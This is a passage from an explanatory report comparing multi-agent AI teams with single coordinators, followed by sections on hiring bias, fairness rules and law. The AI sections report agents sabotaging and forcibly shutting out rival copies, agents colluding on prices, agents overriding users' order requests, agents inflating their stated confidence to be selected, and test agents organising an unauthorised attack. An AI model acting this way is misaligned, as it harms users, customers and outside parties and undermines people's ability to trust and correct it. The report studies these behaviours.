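Here n is the number of users and xᵢ is how much of the desired result user i got. The index is 1 if everyone does equally well. If two of four users get everything they wanted and the others get nothing, it is 2² / (4 × 2) = 0.5. Opus 5 spread its results more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did. But an even result can still be bad, since splitting a budget equally among four jobs may leave all of them unfinished.

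### Unused facts and unread messages

In the merge queue, teams merged the more valuable of two corrections first only 19% to 49% of the time, no better than a random order. The coordinator did so at least 97% of the time.

The clinic tested whether agents could combine facts from different callers. In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to move next week's blood test. His daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. The antibiotic can make warfarin dangerous, so he needs the test today, but neither call shows this by itself. In another version, he gives all the relevant facts in his own call.

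| Model | All facts in one call: coordinator | All facts in one call: team | Scattered facts: coordinator | Scattered facts: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

Scattering the facts hurt most teams badly, but Opus 5's teams did about equally well whether or not the facts were scattered. Their main problem was failing to act on what they knew. For 80% of the patients they missed when facts were scattered, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. These agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered an alternative such as the waiting list. Opus 5's teams scored 81% without messages and about 70% with them, though agents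 without messages could still read one another's notes on the patients' records.

The measured gap between coordinator and team may be slightly too large, because the researchers chose clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well.

In group orders, agents usually sent the request, but it often arrived too late. One such request comes from Darius, who has coeliac disease. His notes ask the group not to spend its tight budget on a special gluten-free meal for him, because two side dishes are enough. Across all the scenarios, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed orders, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Agents received messages at their next turn, so an agent could place the order while some messages were still waiting. Teams honoured 56% to 68% of requests that arrived in time and 19% to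 36% of the others.

In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, agents also changed the order at least once in a way that went against the request, for example by removing the item a user wanted. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person. A Claude model identified these claims, and nobody checked its judgements against people's. The experiments don't show that the changes or the claims caused the low scores.

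### Why no remedy works everywhere

Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies, and each helped in some environments:

| Remedy | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| A leader | Research budget: scores rose by 13 to 57 percentage points | Merge queue with one test machine: Opus 5 fell from 65% to 38%. Group orders: no improvement |
| Stated priorities | Merge queue with one test machine: Opus 5 rose from 65% to 97% | The same scenario: Sonnet 5 rose only from 55% to 67% |
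| Procedural instructions | Clinic: Opus 5 rose from 71% to 95%, Sonnet 5 from 65% to 92% | Group orders: Opus 5 rose from 44% to 58%, still far below the coordinator's 88% |
| Forced reading of messages | Group orders: Opus 5 recovered 73% of failed runs, against 46% when simply trying again | The researchers tested it only in group orders |

A leader helped with the research budget because nobody else was setting priorities. It was an extra agent with no jobs of its own. When instructed to rank jobs by value, it even beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. The comparison favours the leader, because its instructions were to spend tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's were only "Do your best for everyone". In group orders, only the leader could place the order, but it could still do so before reading its messages.

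In the merge queue, the agents needed to know which correction should wait. A list of priorities was enough for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 reached 95% only when it was also told that the last correction on the list had to drop out, but that instruction lowered Opus 5's score to 83%. These tests had only four or five runs per scenario, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Stated priorities also require someone with the authority to set them, such as a release manager who can rank the four corrections, and strangers who share a booking system may have no such person.

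The clinic's most successful instructions required agents to try to take a routine patient's slot before offering an urgent patient anything else. Agents also had to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to book the patient before doing anything that took them away from the task. With these instructions, both models' teams did better than their coordinators, which scored 84% and 74%.

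Instructions helped so much here because the right action was nearly the same for every urgent patient. Most of Opus 5's failures came from agents that had enough information but settled for a later date, and a rule against this corrects each agent separately, without any negotiation. All three sets of instructions the researchers tried included that rule, and Opus 5 scored about the same with each. Each agent also represented only one caller, while the coordinator handled them all. But the result doesn't show that separate agents are better for this job, because the coordinator never received the new instructions, and a fair test would give both the same text.

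Rules worked less well in group orders, where agents had to take account of one another's choices. One rule prohibited agents from changing another person's items without approval from that person's agent. Agents still made more than 90% of such changes before receiving any message from the other person's agent. Forcing an agent to read its messages worked better, because placing the order was a single final step that the platform could block. The research budget has no such step, because agents use its tokens throughout the night.

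### What a single coordinator costs its users

A coordinator can make good decisions partly because it sees everyone's information, including what users might not want to share. In the group-order experiments, it could read everyone's health notes, which separate assistants would have kept apart. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), a test of privacy among agents, found that routing all communication through one coordinator concentrates the risk of leaks at that coordinator.

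*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models serve several users at once. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of requests, some from users who pretended to have permission. GPT-5.6 Sol kept nearly every secret but scored only 60 out of 100 for helping people entitled to the information.

Loyalty is a problem even if nothing leaks. Yang and colleagues describe the coordinator's task as choosing the action a that makes this sum as large as possible, within rules about privacy and authority:

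w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

Uᵢ(a) is how good action a is for user i, and wᵢ is the weight given to that user's interests. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to Iris and nothing to Tom, while another is worth 4 to each. With equal weights, the coordinator chooses the first plan, but an agent working only for Tom would have argued for the second. Someone also has to choose the weights. Yang and colleagues warn that without an explicit rule, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively. GPT-5.6 Sol was also less reliable when users' requests conflicted, carrying out instructions correctly 87% of the time, compared with 94% when the requests were compatible.

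Separate agents can protect their users' privacy, but sharing less can make it harder for them to coordinate. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had five assistants with private calendars arrange meetings. For comparison, they also ran simple rule-based programs. One program scheduled all the meetings by having every assistant tell the organiser exactly how inconvenient each time slot was. Another, which revealed nothing by their measure, scheduled fewer than half. Among the language models, GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its user's inconvenience in only 6% of the messages checked, compared with 29% for the others, and divided the burden of rescheduling least evenly. Yet Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less overall and had the fairest results, so an agent can be both private and fair if it shares the right facts.

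A separate agent isn't automatically a good representative either. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that a user gives an agent private information, a stake in the outcome and the authority to make commitments, and that an agent can close every deal while failing in its duties over all three. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, agents completed nearly all their scheduling and shopping tasks but often got their users a much worse deal than they could have. One likely reason is that they were trained as general assistants. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that openness and eagerness to agree make an agent easy to exploit when it bargains for someone.

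A group can also be unfair if some users have more capable agents than others. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees. For the same item, a seller with the stronger of two models got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with the stronger model paid $2.45 less, when the median price was only $12. The employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker model apparently didn't notice their disadvantage. A shared coordinator would remove this inequality, though it could still favour some users over others.

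A compromise would be to keep separate agents and let a coordinator decide from their reports, but the agents then have a reason to exaggerate. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models raised their stated confidence by about 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, when higher confidence made the system more likely to select them. Hoshino and colleagues found similar behaviour under the Boston mechanism, a matching rule, where agents that misstated their preferences got better partners at other agents' expense.

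### Agents with contradictory instructions

Users could compromise in the scenarios so far, but Anthropic also tested a case in which only one user could succeed. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. The copies soon treated one another as deliberate obstacles and began to sabotage one another's work.

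Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. Some runs ended with one agent shutting the others out by force, some with all but one agent giving up, and some with a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Greater ability doesn't guarantee restraint, because agents using the Mythos models often shut the others out before reaching a truce.

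A truce can also conflict with an agent's loyalty to its user. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. In many other truces, the agents asked a person to intervene, which leaves the choice with the users.

### Good for the members, bad for everyone else

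*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites a classification of how groups of agents fail. Agents that share a goal may coordinate badly, and agents whose goals differ may fight. Agents may also collude, meaning they cooperate when they shouldn't.

In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices by watching the public listings. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews research finding that older pricing programs could also keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which in February 2026 proposed common prices to its rivals while running a simulated vending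 business.

These sellers were effective as groups. Suppose each unit costs them $10, and competition holds the price at $10.50, at which they sell 100 units and earn $50 in total. If they agree on $14 and sell 80 units, they earn $320. The sellers gain $270, but customers pay $280 more for the 80 units they still buy and go without the other 20. If v(S) is the members' profit, a program that searches for the best group will favour sellers who are good at colluding. To avoid this, its designer has to subtract harm to outsiders from v or rule out groups that cause it.

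The choice of members can make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that similar language-model agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when some agents were more patient than others and 7% when they had unequal access to data. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion, but mixing larger and smaller models didn't, because the smaller ones could follow a leader. Some features that make honest teamwork easier, such as shared information, may therefore also make collusion easier.

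An assistant's loyalty to its user doesn't protect other people. *AI loyalty* (2020) discusses an objection by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a loyal assistant could obey the law and still violate social norms on its user's behalf. The paper replies that true loyalty includes respecting the user's values and manners. This protects others only if the user would object to the harm, and a shop owner may welcome high prices.

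Agents can also form a harmful group without being told to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing organised themselves without authorisation and attacked another company. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a group can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has alone, so testing each agent separately isn't enough. He also describes how possible remedies conflict. Training agents to defer to a group may reduce fights like the one over programming languages, but it could make collusion more likely. Training them to resist exploitation may instead make them more stubborn about their own goals and harder for people to correct.

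## Selecting people: evidence, bias and testing

A user can test a language model on a hundred practice tasks before adding it to a team, and can replace it if the team does badly. An employer or university usually has to accept or reject people without seeing them work with the rest of the group, so it has to choose by traits that have been associated with good results in other teams.

### Which traits predict a good team

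Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies to give the average correlation between a trait and team performance. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) cites two meta-analyses on members' average cognitive ability, and *Personality and team performance* is a meta-analysis on personality. The largest on diversity is *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), which includes 2,638 results from 615 reports.

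The last column below converts each correlation r into the chance that, of two teams picked at random, the one with more of the trait does better. If both the trait and performance follow a bell curve, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Trait | Correlation with performance | Chance that the team with more of it does better |
|---|---|---|
| Average cognitive ability | 0.29 to 0.40 | 59% to 63% |
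| Average agreeableness | 0.24 | 58% |
| Average conscientiousness | 0.20 | 56% |
| Variation in agreeableness | −0.12 | 46% |
| Variation in conscientiousness | −0.24 | 42% |
| Job-related diversity, such as in profession or years of service | 0.04 | 51% |
| Cognitive diversity, mostly in education | 0.02 | 51% |
| Demographic diversity | 0.01 | 50% |

Ability predicts performance best, and a newer meta-analysis, *Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness* (Qu, 2024), found the same. But a selector who always chose the team with higher ability would still pick the worse performer about four times in ten. The collective intelligence factor, at 0.26, is no better a predictor. Qu concludes that choosing members for performance is often impractical, and suggests that organisations develop their teams instead.

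A team's average can also hide one very low score. Four people who each score 5 for agreeableness have the same average as four who score 7, 6, 6 and 1. In *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance* (2007), a team's lowest agreeableness score strongly predicted its performance in real workplaces, so the second team would probably do worse. Personality made almost no difference in laboratory experiments, perhaps because a difficult colleague does less harm in an afternoon than in a year. More talent isn't always better either. The National Research Council cites a study in which basketball and football teams with the highest proportion of top players did worse than teams with a moderate proportion.

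### Why diversity predicts so little

The average correlations for diversity are close to zero, but Wallrich and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.17 and 0.22 in 80% of settings, so diversity helps some teams and harms others. It helped slightly more in research and development teams (0.06) than in others (0.02), and slightly more when tasks were complex. But none of the conditions the researchers had planned to test accounted for even 1% of the variation, so nobody can yet predict which teams will benefit.

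A 2011 meta-analysis cited by the National Research Council found stronger correlations: 0.11 for diversity of profession, −0.13 for race and −0.09 for gender. With many more studies, Wallrich and colleagues found a tiny positive correlation for gender and none for race that they could distinguish from zero. The earlier numbers were therefore not a good reason for employers to avoid mixed teams.

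These results leave open whether complementary members help a group. About 60% of the measures of cognitive diversity recorded only the level or subject of people's education, and two people with different degrees can still fail on the same problems. Measuring complementarity means giving candidates the same tasks and comparing their mistakes, as people do when selecting language models. The data are also weighted toward top management teams, which supplied 43% of the results.

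How traits are combined also matters. Suppose two teams each have two biologists and two physicists, and two women and two men. In the first team, both biologists are women and both physicists are men. In the second, each field has one woman and one man. The teams are equally diverse in field and in gender, but the first could more easily split into two camps, for example if it has money for only one doctoral student. Psychologists call such a potential split a faultline. The National Research Council cites evidence that subgroups of equal size help a team if they differ in knowledge, but harm it if they differ in age and gender. A program could therefore look for teams in which differences in expertise don't coincide with demographic ones.

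### What data to collect

Saxena proposed that researchers start by interviewing experienced hiring managers and admissions officers, watching them at work, and making sure the data include whatever these selectors notice in a candidate. Saxena also warned that "fit", which interviewers often try to judge, may mean little more than similarity to the interviewer.

That warning rests mainly on *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012). Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite American investment banks, law firms and consulting firms, 40 in each industry, and observed a hiring committee. According to PCRecruiter (2012), a recruitment software company, over half of these evaluators ranked cultural fit as their top criterion at the interview stage. They wanted competent people who also shared their hobbies and experiences, and they often gave this more weight than concerns about productivity.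 In a later talk reported by Kellogg Insight, Rivera said that firms which hire this way get "a copy of your existing employees". Many of the shared hobbies were expensive, so applicants from poorer families were at a disadvantage.

Interviews can reveal what evaluators value, but field experiments better measure how many people lose a job because of it. In one that Saxena cites, Pager, Bonikowski and Western (2009) sent young men with equivalent résumés and similar interpersonal skills to apply in person for hundreds of entry-level jobs in New York City. White applicants received a callback or job offer 31% of the time, Latino applicants 25% and black applicants 15%. In a second set of applications, only the white applicant had a criminal record, and the rates were 17%, 15% and 13%, so black and Latino applicants with clean records did no better than a white applicant just out of prison.

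Later experiments suggest that stereotypes affect which applicants employers call back. *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates* (Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues, 2024) combined North American studies in which employers received pairs of résumés that differed only in signals such as gender or ethnicity. People's perceptions of a social group's warmth and competence predicted how often its members heard back.

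### How a model learns to prefer golfers

A model that learns from such decisions can strengthen the preference. Suppose a firm trains a model on interviewers' ratings of 200 candidates, all equally good at the job, half of whom play golf. The interviewers rated 60% of the golfers as a good fit, but only 30% of the others.

The firm then has 20 places for 100 new applicants, who are again equally good and half of whom are golfers. If interviewers chose as they did before, they would hire about 13 golfers and 7 others. The model predicts a 60% chance of a good fit for every golfer and 30% for everyone else, so if the firm hires the applicants with the highest predictions, all 20 will be golfers.

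Deleting golf from the data helps only a little if other facts in the data help predict it. Suppose 80% of golfers went to private schools, but 20% of non-golfers did. The model will predict a 54% chance of a good fit for private-school applicants and 36% for the rest, so all 20 places go to people from private schools. On average, 16 of them play golf.

The firm would do better to train the model on how well people did the job. Managers' appraisals may contain the same preference as the interview ratings, so measures such as completed work are safer. But the firm has these measures only for the people it hired.

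### The candidates nobody sees at work

Suppose managers judge 50 of 100 applicants to be a good fit and hire them, and 40 of the 50 do well. An 80% success rate seems to show that the managers judge people well, but it depends on how the rejected applicants would have done:

| Rejected applicants who would have done well | Their success rate | What the managers' judgement was worth |
|---|---|---|
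| 20 of 50 | 40% | Much better than choosing at random |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | No better than choosing at random |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | Worse than choosing at random |

The firm's records are identical in all three cases. Saxena points out that selectors never observe these missing outcomes, which statisticians call counterfactuals, so they can't learn from the good candidates they turned away. A model trained on the same records can't either.

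To find out, the firm could hire a random sample of the rejected applicants. About 20 would usually be enough to tell a success rate of 40% from one of 80%. Telling 70% from 80% would take nearly 300 people in each group, more than most firms could hire as an experiment.

If the firm wants to know whether a program chooses better than its managers, it can save effort by testing only the cases where they disagree, since a hire they agree on can't be used to compare them. In each of these cases, the firm can toss a coin to decide whose choice to follow, and later compare how the two sets of people did.

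Teams add a further complication, because a rejected applicant might have done well in one team and badly in another. An employer can study this without turning anyone away, by assigning new hires to teams at random. If managers chose the teams, they could put their favourites together, and it would be hard to tell the effects of the mix of people from those of favouritism. Wallrich and colleagues cite a related field experiment in which student teams started real companies. Teams with more varied cognitive abilities did better, whatever their average ability.

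Such trials need many people because each team counts as one result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.29, the lower figure for ability, an employer would need about 90 teams, or 450 people in teams of five. To detect a correlation of 0.04, the figure for job-related diversity, it would need about 4,900 teams. An effect that small is safe to ignore, and no ordinary company has enough staff to confirm it.

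A staggered introduction suits organisations that want everyone to have the new system eventually. A company with twelve offices could start using a team-formation program in three of them each quarter, in random order. The offices still waiting show how results would have changed without the program, for example because the economy improved. But twelve offices is a small sample, and teams formed in the last quarter have little time to produce results.

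### Measuring success at work and in a class

Saxena suggests judging a work team by job targets, such as sales or a product launch, and a university class by its graduation rate and how many students have jobs or places in graduate school. Results for a class take about four years.

These measures don't separate what the group added from what its members brought. Suppose four salespeople each sold 100 units last year, then sold 440 in total this year as a team. If sales in the rest of the company also rose by 10%, the team added none of the extra 40 units. Similarly, a class of excellent students would probably graduate even if they never spoke to one another.

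If the purpose of a class is for students to learn from each other, a university could assign them to seminar groups at random and test them individually afterwards. It could then see whether students learn more in some kinds of group than in others, after adjusting for their earlier grades. The experiment would cover only what happens in seminars, but it would take one term instead of four years.

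An employer should also record who leaves, because a team that meets its target and then loses half its members may have been badly chosen.

### Where human judgement comes in

Saxena proposes that managers interview the candidates a model recommends, since they may notice things that aren't in the data. A manager may know, for instance, that two excellent engineers can't stand each other. But if the managers then choose by fit, they bring back the preference for golfers at the last step.

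The firm can reduce this risk by having managers answer specific questions about the job before they see the program's recommendation. They should also give a written reason whenever they overrule it. After a year or two, the firm can check which reasons led to better teams. If overruling the program helped when managers cited known conflicts but not when they cited "fit", the firm can accept only known conflicts as a reason.

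Managers have no established formula to enforce. Boyce-Jacino and Harrington note that many individual traits clearly matter to teams, but that psychologists have few guidelines for mixing them. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) adds that whether a practice suits a team depends on features such as the team's size, its complexity and how far apart its members work.

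### How selection changes the pool

A selection program also affects who applies next. Once word spreads that the firm hires only golfers, some applicants will take up golf and others will stop applying. Suppose 50 golfers still apply, but the number of non-golfers falls from 50 to 10. Golfers' share of applicants rises from 50% to 83%, while their share of hires stays at 100%. An audit that compares these two shares would show a smaller gap, although the program is as biased as before.

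The firm also gets less information about the people it discourages, so its estimates for them become less reliable. Saxena points out that most research on fairness treats selection as a single event and misses such effects. Tracking the number and background of applicants over several years would reveal some of these effects. Hiring a few people at random from those the program ranks low would keep new information coming in and give discouraged applicants some reason to apply.

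### Fairness rules and what they cost

A designer can add fairness rules to the optimisation problem in the same way as limits on size and cost. Let n be the number of team members from a particular demographic group. Three common rules are:

- **Quota:** n is at least some minimum.
- **Balance:** n divided by the team's size is close to the group's share of the whole pool.
- **No lone member:** n is never exactly 1.

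The rules can conflict. If a class of 24 includes six women, dividing them evenly among six teams of four leaves each woman as the only one in her team. A program could avoid this by putting two women in each of three teams and none in the other three, but the teams would then be unbalanced, so the designer has to decide which rule matters more.

If the program knows v exactly, a fairness rule can never raise the best value it can reach, because the rule only removes options. But it can improve the actual result if the program's estimates are biased. Suppose a firm wants two of three candidates, and a team's value is the sum of its members' values. Dana and Eli went to private schools and have scores of 10 and 8. Faye went to a state school and has a score of 7. Without a rule, the program picks Dana and Eli. With a quota of at least one person from a state school, it picks Dana and Faye:

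| | True value of Dana and Eli | True value of Dana and Faye | Effect of the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the scores are accurate | 18 | 17 | Loses 1 |
| Faye's score is 2 points too low | 18 | 19 | Gains 1 |

The scores look the same either way, so the firm can't use them to tell whether the quota helps. If it knew the size of the bias, it could correct Faye's score and choose the better team without a quota.

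A rule can also make the search longer. Ahmed and colleagues simulated a firm that had to accept or reject people as they arrived and wanted one person from each of three equally common professions. It had to interview a median of five people to fill three places. They argue that interviews usually cost little compared with salaries, so an employer may accept the extra interviews. In another of their examples, people from one profession are worth 3 each and those from the other two are worth 1 each. Three people from the most valuable profession are therefore worth 9 in total, while a group with one person from each profession is worth 5. This comparison assumes that people from different professions don't improve one another's work, although that benefit is often the reason for mixing them.

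### Study groups at Berkeley

Kohli, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Inclusive Study Group Formation At Scale*, tried out a rule against lone members in an online engineering course with more than 1,000 students at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 2020. Students could form their own study group, ask for one or work alone, and the choice had no effect on their grades. The program formed groups as follows:

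1. It sorted students by time zone, then by the days and times when they could meet, and then by year, courses and other preferences. Students with several free times went provisionally into several sets.
2. It made groups of four to six within these sets, starting with the smallest sets.
3. It looked for students who were the only member of their race or gender in a group, paired them with others who shared both, and combined these pairs or trios into new groups.
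4. In weeks 5 and 9, students could ask for a different group.

A large class makes the third step easier. If 1% of students are black, a class of 1,000 has about ten black students, while a class of 100 has about one, who will be the only black student in any group.

Of the 477 students in the study, 334 asked for a group. About 74% of these felt comfortable asking questions in their group, compared with 93% of those who had formed their own, many of whom already knew each other. About 29% asked to change groups at least once. Nearly half the students had trouble scheduling meetings, although the program gave schedules the highest priority. This was likely in part because students' timetables changed.

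Kohli and colleagues found few significant differences between the experiences of underrepresented students and others. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since only six black students were in groups the program formed. Women asked for a group more often than men (74% versus 68%), but this difference could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. Hispanic students were more likely to ask for a new group (48% versus 28%), which suggests that the program's first choice worked less well for them.

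Belonging to a study group didn't correlate with exam results. Students who felt comfortable in their group scored 72% on the final exam, and the others scored 66%. However, confident students may both feel more comfortable and do better in exams.

The researchers decided against a randomised trial because keeping students out of study groups would have been unethical. They could instead have placed everyone who asked in a study group and used the third step on only some groups, chosen at random, to test whether avoiding lone members helps. Ahmed and colleagues' trial with online workers also leaves the main question open, because it measured how diverse the teams became but not whether they did better work.

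### What the law allows

In the European Union, data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The AI Act of 2024 classifies programs that select job applicants or admit students as high-risk and requires safeguards such as checking data for bias and providing for human oversight. Programs that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits are also high-risk, so a program that forms work teams by personality probably is too. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act already bans most programs that infer the emotions of employees or students, which rules out some ways of analysing interviews.

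American employers may not discriminate by race, sex, religion or national origin, whether a manager or a program makes the choice. The law also bars criteria that seem neutral but exclude one of these groups more than others, unless the employer can show that the job requires them. A preference for golfers could be illegal if it mostly excluded women, but not merely because it excluded poorer applicants. A 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to give low priority to cases about seemingly neutral criteria, though rejected applicants can still sue. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited for bias and to notify candidates that they use them.

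The same laws limit the remedies. Hiring quotas by race or sex are generally illegal in the United States. Assigning staff to teams by race or sex is also risky, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that employees who challenge a transfer as discriminatory need to show only some harm, not serious harm. In 2023, two years after Saxena's paper, the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It is less clear how far that ruling affects the grouping of students already enrolled, as in Berkeley's third step. Rules that use other characteristics, such as being the first in one's family to attend university, carry less legal risk.
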